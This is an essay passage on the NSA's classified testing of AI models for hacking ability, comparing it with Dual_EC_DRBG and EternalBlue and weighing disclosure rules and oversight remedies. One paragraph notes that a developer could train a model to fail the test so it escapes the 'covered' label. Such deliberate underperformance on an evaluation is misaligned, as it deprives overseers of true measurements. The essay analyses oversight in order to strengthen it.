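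The NSA gives some weight to the public's losses, partly because the American government runs much of the same software as everyone else. It helped strengthen the Data Encryption Standard against an attack that few people knew about, and in 2020 it reported a serious flaw in Windows. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, 2026) says that NSA hackers thought some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the manufacturers. But the agency also kept EternalBlue secret for a reported five years, and it very likely built the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG.

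A recent case also seems to count in the NSA's favour. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the cyber agency CISA and the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, did not name the affected systems and urged faster upgrades. An agency determined to exploit every weakness would have kept quiet, but the NSA could not have counted on keeping these discoveries secret because the companies had made them. Weaknesses known only to the NSA would be a better test, but outsiders hear about them only when the agency chooses to report them or loses control of them.

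### What secrecy hid

Experts had publicly discussed a possible back door in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG since 2007, but NIST advised against using it only after the newspaper reports of September 2013. Those reports contained no new mathematics, but they revealed that the NSA had a programme for weakening commercial encryption. Until then, even experts who understood the design had not known the agency's intentions. Publishing the NSA's AI test questions would likewise tell outsiders little about what the agency does with the models.

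Secrecy can also protect plain mistakes. Deeks argues that it encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among officials who mean well. The NSA, for example, broke the court's rules for its telephone programme every day for more than two years, and nobody at the agency fully understood the system.

Some critics worked inside the government. Timothy Edgar, who tells his story in Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016), had testified against expanded surveillance as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union. In 2006 he joined a new office that advised the director of national intelligence on civil liberties. But an adviser on secret programmes can't seek support from outside experts or voters, and the bulk collection of telephone records continued for nine years after he joined.

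### Damage to honest work

The best evidence that exposure harms honest work is that ISO's experts rejected the NSA's Simon and Speck ciphers, although nobody had found a back door in them. But outsiders still took much of the agency's other work seriously. Microsoft publicly credited the NSA for reporting the Windows flaw, and engineers still weigh its advice on post-quantum encryption. NIST had issued the corrupted generator under its own name, yet Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST was still the only viable source of internationally trusted cryptographic standards.

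Distrust did the most damage where people had to take the NSA's word, as when the agency refused to tell ISO's experts which attacks it knew about. This effect is narrower than the one argued for, but it applies to a classified AI benchmark, which outsiders would also have to take on trust.

Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. The ISO votes support her prediction, although the order doesn't ask the NSA to certify that any model is safe, only to identify models that are unusually good at hacking. The greater danger for AI risk work is that people might ignore an accurate warning. If it came out that the NSA had used an early look at one model to spy on allies, foreign governments could dismiss its next warning as a pretext. Civilian testers who work with the agency might also lose credibility, as NIST did in 2013.

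### One model, two uses

The NSA has already tried one AI model for both of its missions. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

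In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, General Joshua Rudd promised to keep a "strategic balance" between the jobs he would hold at once. They included director of the NSA, commander of Cyber Command and National Manager, the official responsible for protecting the government's most sensitive systems. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel (2025) points out that chief AI officers at the national security agencies face a similar problem, because they have to promote AI and also make sure that it is well tested.

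In one respect, the NSA's temptation with AI is the opposite of what it was in 2013. The NSA gained if other people underestimated the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, but it may gain by exaggerating an AI model's abilities, because developers offer the government early access to models that the NSA has labelled as covered. An agency that wanted access to as many models as possible would set the threshold for coverage too low, though developers could at least notice if it labelled one of their weak models as covered. The temptation to hide a danger comes later, when a model finds flaws in other companies' software.

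Some defenders of secrecy accept that the government wants the models for attack as well as defence. In Semafor, Reed Albergotti writes that the testing framework is really meant to give the government a head start that could be valuable in offensive and defensive cyber operations. That may be a good reason to want early access, but it also means that the government has its own use for what it finds in testing.

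### What defenders of secret testing can say

The NSA knows much more than outside testers about what Chinese or Russian hackers can already do without a model like Mythos, which matters for deciding where the threshold should be. Outsiders can evidently measure what a model can do. More than a hundred security experts told the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA's extra knowledge is a strong argument for consulting it, but a weaker one for giving it the final decision. NIST consulted the agency about Dual_EC_DRBG, and the experts who reviewed the failure wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice.

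There is also a good case for keeping the test questions secret. Hickok accepts that classification stops adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. Publishing the questions would also make the results unreliable. If a model can solve 30 of 100 problems, a developer could train it on the answers until it solved 90, or train it to fail until it solved only 5 and avoided the label.

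Exam boards deal with this by keeping the questions secret but publishing the syllabus and the pass mark. The government could likewise publish the kinds of task, the scoring method and the threshold. Some developers might then build models that stay just below the threshold, but if the test is sound, those models would be less dangerous. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, note that the order doesn't settle which factors will decide the threshold or how much the public will learn about them.

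Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* goes further and treats openness as a basic principle of security. Its examples are open-source software and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws). The comparison is imperfect because a program's owner can fix a flaw after it is published, while a test question stops being useful once it is published.

The best objection to the comparison with 2013 is that a secret test doesn't change anyone's software, even if the NSA's score is wrong, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG put a weakness into the products that used it. EternalBlue is therefore a better precedent for most of what could go wrong. In that case, the NSA found an existing flaw in Windows and kept quiet about it. Each time a test turns up a new flaw, the agency again has to choose whether to disclose it.

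The models could also be stolen, as EternalBlue was. Defense One explains that "access" might mean using a model through the company's own service or running a version of it inside a government network. A copy on a government network would give thieves another target.

Outsiders can repeat much of the testing, whereas nobody outside the NSA could calculate the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG. If the agency overlooked a dangerous model, Britain's AI Security Institute or the developer itself might well catch the mistake. But outsiders can check the NSA's labels only if they know them, and under the order officials share assessments "as appropriate". Hickok adds that academics, journalists and smaller companies won't know where the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Outsiders also can't repeat a decision about whether to report a flaw.

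Albergotti reports that the White House does not plan to publish the framework, but he thinks it contains little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If he is right, secrecy protects very little. An immature science also needs outside critics more than a mature one does. Outside researchers, for example, broke the encryption method SIKE.

### A flaw found in a classified test

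Suppose a company gives the NSA a new model on 1 September, 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The agency's testers plant a known flaw in a copy of a remote-access program that American hospitals and several foreign ministries use, then ask the model to break in. The model finds a different flaw, which nobody has reported, and the testers confirm that it can be exploited.

The testers and their managers now know about the flaw. Whether the AI company knows depends on where the model ran. If it ran on the company's own servers, the company may have a record of everything the model did. If it ran on a classified network, the company may see only the final assessment, or not even that. The maker of the remote-access program and the hospitals don't know about the flaw.

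The NSA should then submit the flaw to the board that runs the vulnerabilities equities process. Homeland Security might argue for telling the manufacturer, and the NSA for keeping the flaw secret a little longer so it can continue reading the foreign ministries' files. If they can't agree, the board votes.

The order, as the White House published it, has no rule for flaws that a model finds during a test, and it doesn't require the NSA to send the results of classified tests to the new clearinghouse for software flaws. Lawyers could even argue that such a flaw is exempt from review, because the equities process has an exception for flaws that an agency obtains under a non-disclosure agreement, and the order promises AI developers "nondisclosure requirements". That reading would be strained, since the promise seems meant to protect the developer's secrets, not flaws in another company's product.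 But government lawyers once persuaded a secret court that everyone's telephone records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

The number of flaws may be a bigger problem than the law. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023, while Mythos could find thousands. A board that considered ten a day would need 200 working days to review 2,000, and the flaws would stay unfixed in the meantime. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change to handle the large number of flaws AI will find.

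Few people could object to a decision to keep the flaw. Homeland Security, Commerce or Treasury could argue against it on the board but might lose the vote. The AI company might not know, and if it did, it might be bound to secrecy or reluctant to annoy the government. The order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. Hickok points out that it also requires no unclassified summary and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

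The model's release would probably shorten the time the flaw stays secret. Suppose that 20 partners get the model on 1 October and each has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw within a month. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real figure could be much lower, because few partners might examine the affected program and their searches, all using the same model, would tend to succeed or fail together. Even so, the NSA could hardly expect, as it did with EternalBlue, to be the only one that knew about the flaw for long.

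This is a good reason to report the flaw at once. But the government helps choose the partners, and a spy agency that wanted to keep using the flaw would have a reason to leave the program's maker off the list. On the other hand, the order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, small banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Some of these organizations could eventually find such flaws themselves.

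Anthropic and the intelligence agencies have already tested Mythos on highly secure government systems, and it found flaws within hours, an official told the Associated Press anonymously. Senator Mark Warner had earlier told a hearing that, according to Rudd, it "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official was more cautious, saying that finding a flaw within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time. The NSA had a strong reason to fix these flaws because they were in the government's own systems. Yet the public learned about them from a senator's brief remark and an anonymous source. If any were in commercial software, other customers had them too, and the public accounts leave open whether anyone told the manufacturers.

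### Remedies and their record

Most of the remedies for the NSA's conflict of interest have a counterpart in the reforms that followed the Snowden disclosures.

| Remedy | Nearest counterpart | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian evaluator | NIST's reformed work on standards | Cryptographers came back |
| Published methods, with classified details withheld | The 2017 charter of the equities process | The rules became public, but the decisions stayed secret |
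| Cleared outside auditors | PCLOB | It showed how little the telephone records had achieved, then lost its quorum in 2025 |
| Adversarial advocate | Outside experts in the surveillance court | They won some important arguments, but judges rarely appoint them in individual cases |
| Dated disclosure duties | The deadline for declassifying the court's 2026 opinion | Officials missed it |
| Protected channels for staff | Whistleblower protection for intelligence workers | Congress extended it to contractors in 2018 |

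Hickok, who points to CAISI's existing tests, wanted the order to create a strong public standard for evaluating AI. NIST's recovery supports her view, but NIST recovered by hiring more experts and working in the open, while CAISI is small and has apparently stopped publishing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model testing* (2026) relays a report that, before the order, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, disagreed over who should evaluate models. The order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour. If CAISI got the job back without more staff, it would have to rely on the NSA's judgement, as NIST did in 2006, when it had only four cryptographers.

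Publishing the rules has fewer drawbacks, but its record is mixed. When the White House published the equities charter, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson welcomed it as a step toward transparency in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017). Less than four years later, Kenway and Garcia still found too little accountability, transparency and public trust in the process in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021). Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI. Patel worries that they would publish boilerplate, but she points out that the government has released redacted court opinions about surveillance programmes it had long hidden. The government can probably reveal more about AI than it claims.

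In a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests that NIST publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. The criteria needn't contain any secrets about hacking, and they would make it harder to leave out the maker of a vulnerable program without a good reason.

Liu also proposes outside auditors. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which contractors run. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

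But a centre that is independent of developers can still depend on the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that each centre must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The NSA sponsors one of Liu's examples, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centre's staff could catch technical errors in the benchmark but would be badly placed to question the NSA's motives.

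Deeks also suggests a more independent expert board, possibly modelled on PCLOB. Patel supports the idea but thinks PCLOB would need a much broader mission and more money to do the job. Judging by the dismissals of 2025, members would also need legal protection that the courts are willing to uphold.

An advocate needs a neutral decision-maker to persuade. The surveillance court has judges, but the NSA's director would be both a party to the argument and its judge. The equities board is a better place for an advocate with a security clearance, who could speak for the people who use the vulnerable software. The board has no such role now. The court's experience suggests the advocate should see every serious flaw, because officials may not recognise which cases need a second opinion.

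Deadlines have worked badly when missing them had no consequences. The administration has published neither the surveillance court's opinion of March 2026 nor the testing framework due on 1 August. The 2015 deadline for renewing Section 215 had a consequence, because the power would expire if Congress did nothing. Congress could set a similar default for flaws found in AI tests by requiring the NSA to report each one to the manufacturer within 90 days unless the board voted to keep it secret.

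Deeks wants Congress to require regular reports on national security AI, perhaps modelled on those for covert action or offensive cyber operations. Patel replies that such reports suit separate, identifiable events, whereas many AI systems run all the time. She also doubts that members of Congress have the expertise to judge them. Her first objection applies less to testing, because finding a flaw is a separate event with a date.

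Staff may be the only people who see a bad decision being made. Snowden was a contractor, and the rules in 2013 gave contractors little protection for reporting wrongdoing through official channels. Deeks counts whistleblowers, government lawyers, allies and technology companies among the possible checks on secret uses of AI. But at a panel on her book, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman said that intelligence staff now had to give the president what he wanted or lose their jobs. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Deeks had become more pessimistic about the technology companies. She has good reason, since none of the telephone companies challenged the bulk collection orders before the leak.

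AI companies are in a somewhat different position, because their own engineers may be able to see what the government does with a model. Suppose an engineer learns from the company's records that the NSA has kept the flaw in the hospitals' software. A protected channel would be useful only if it let the engineer tell an inspector general or the intelligence committees without losing their job or security clearance.
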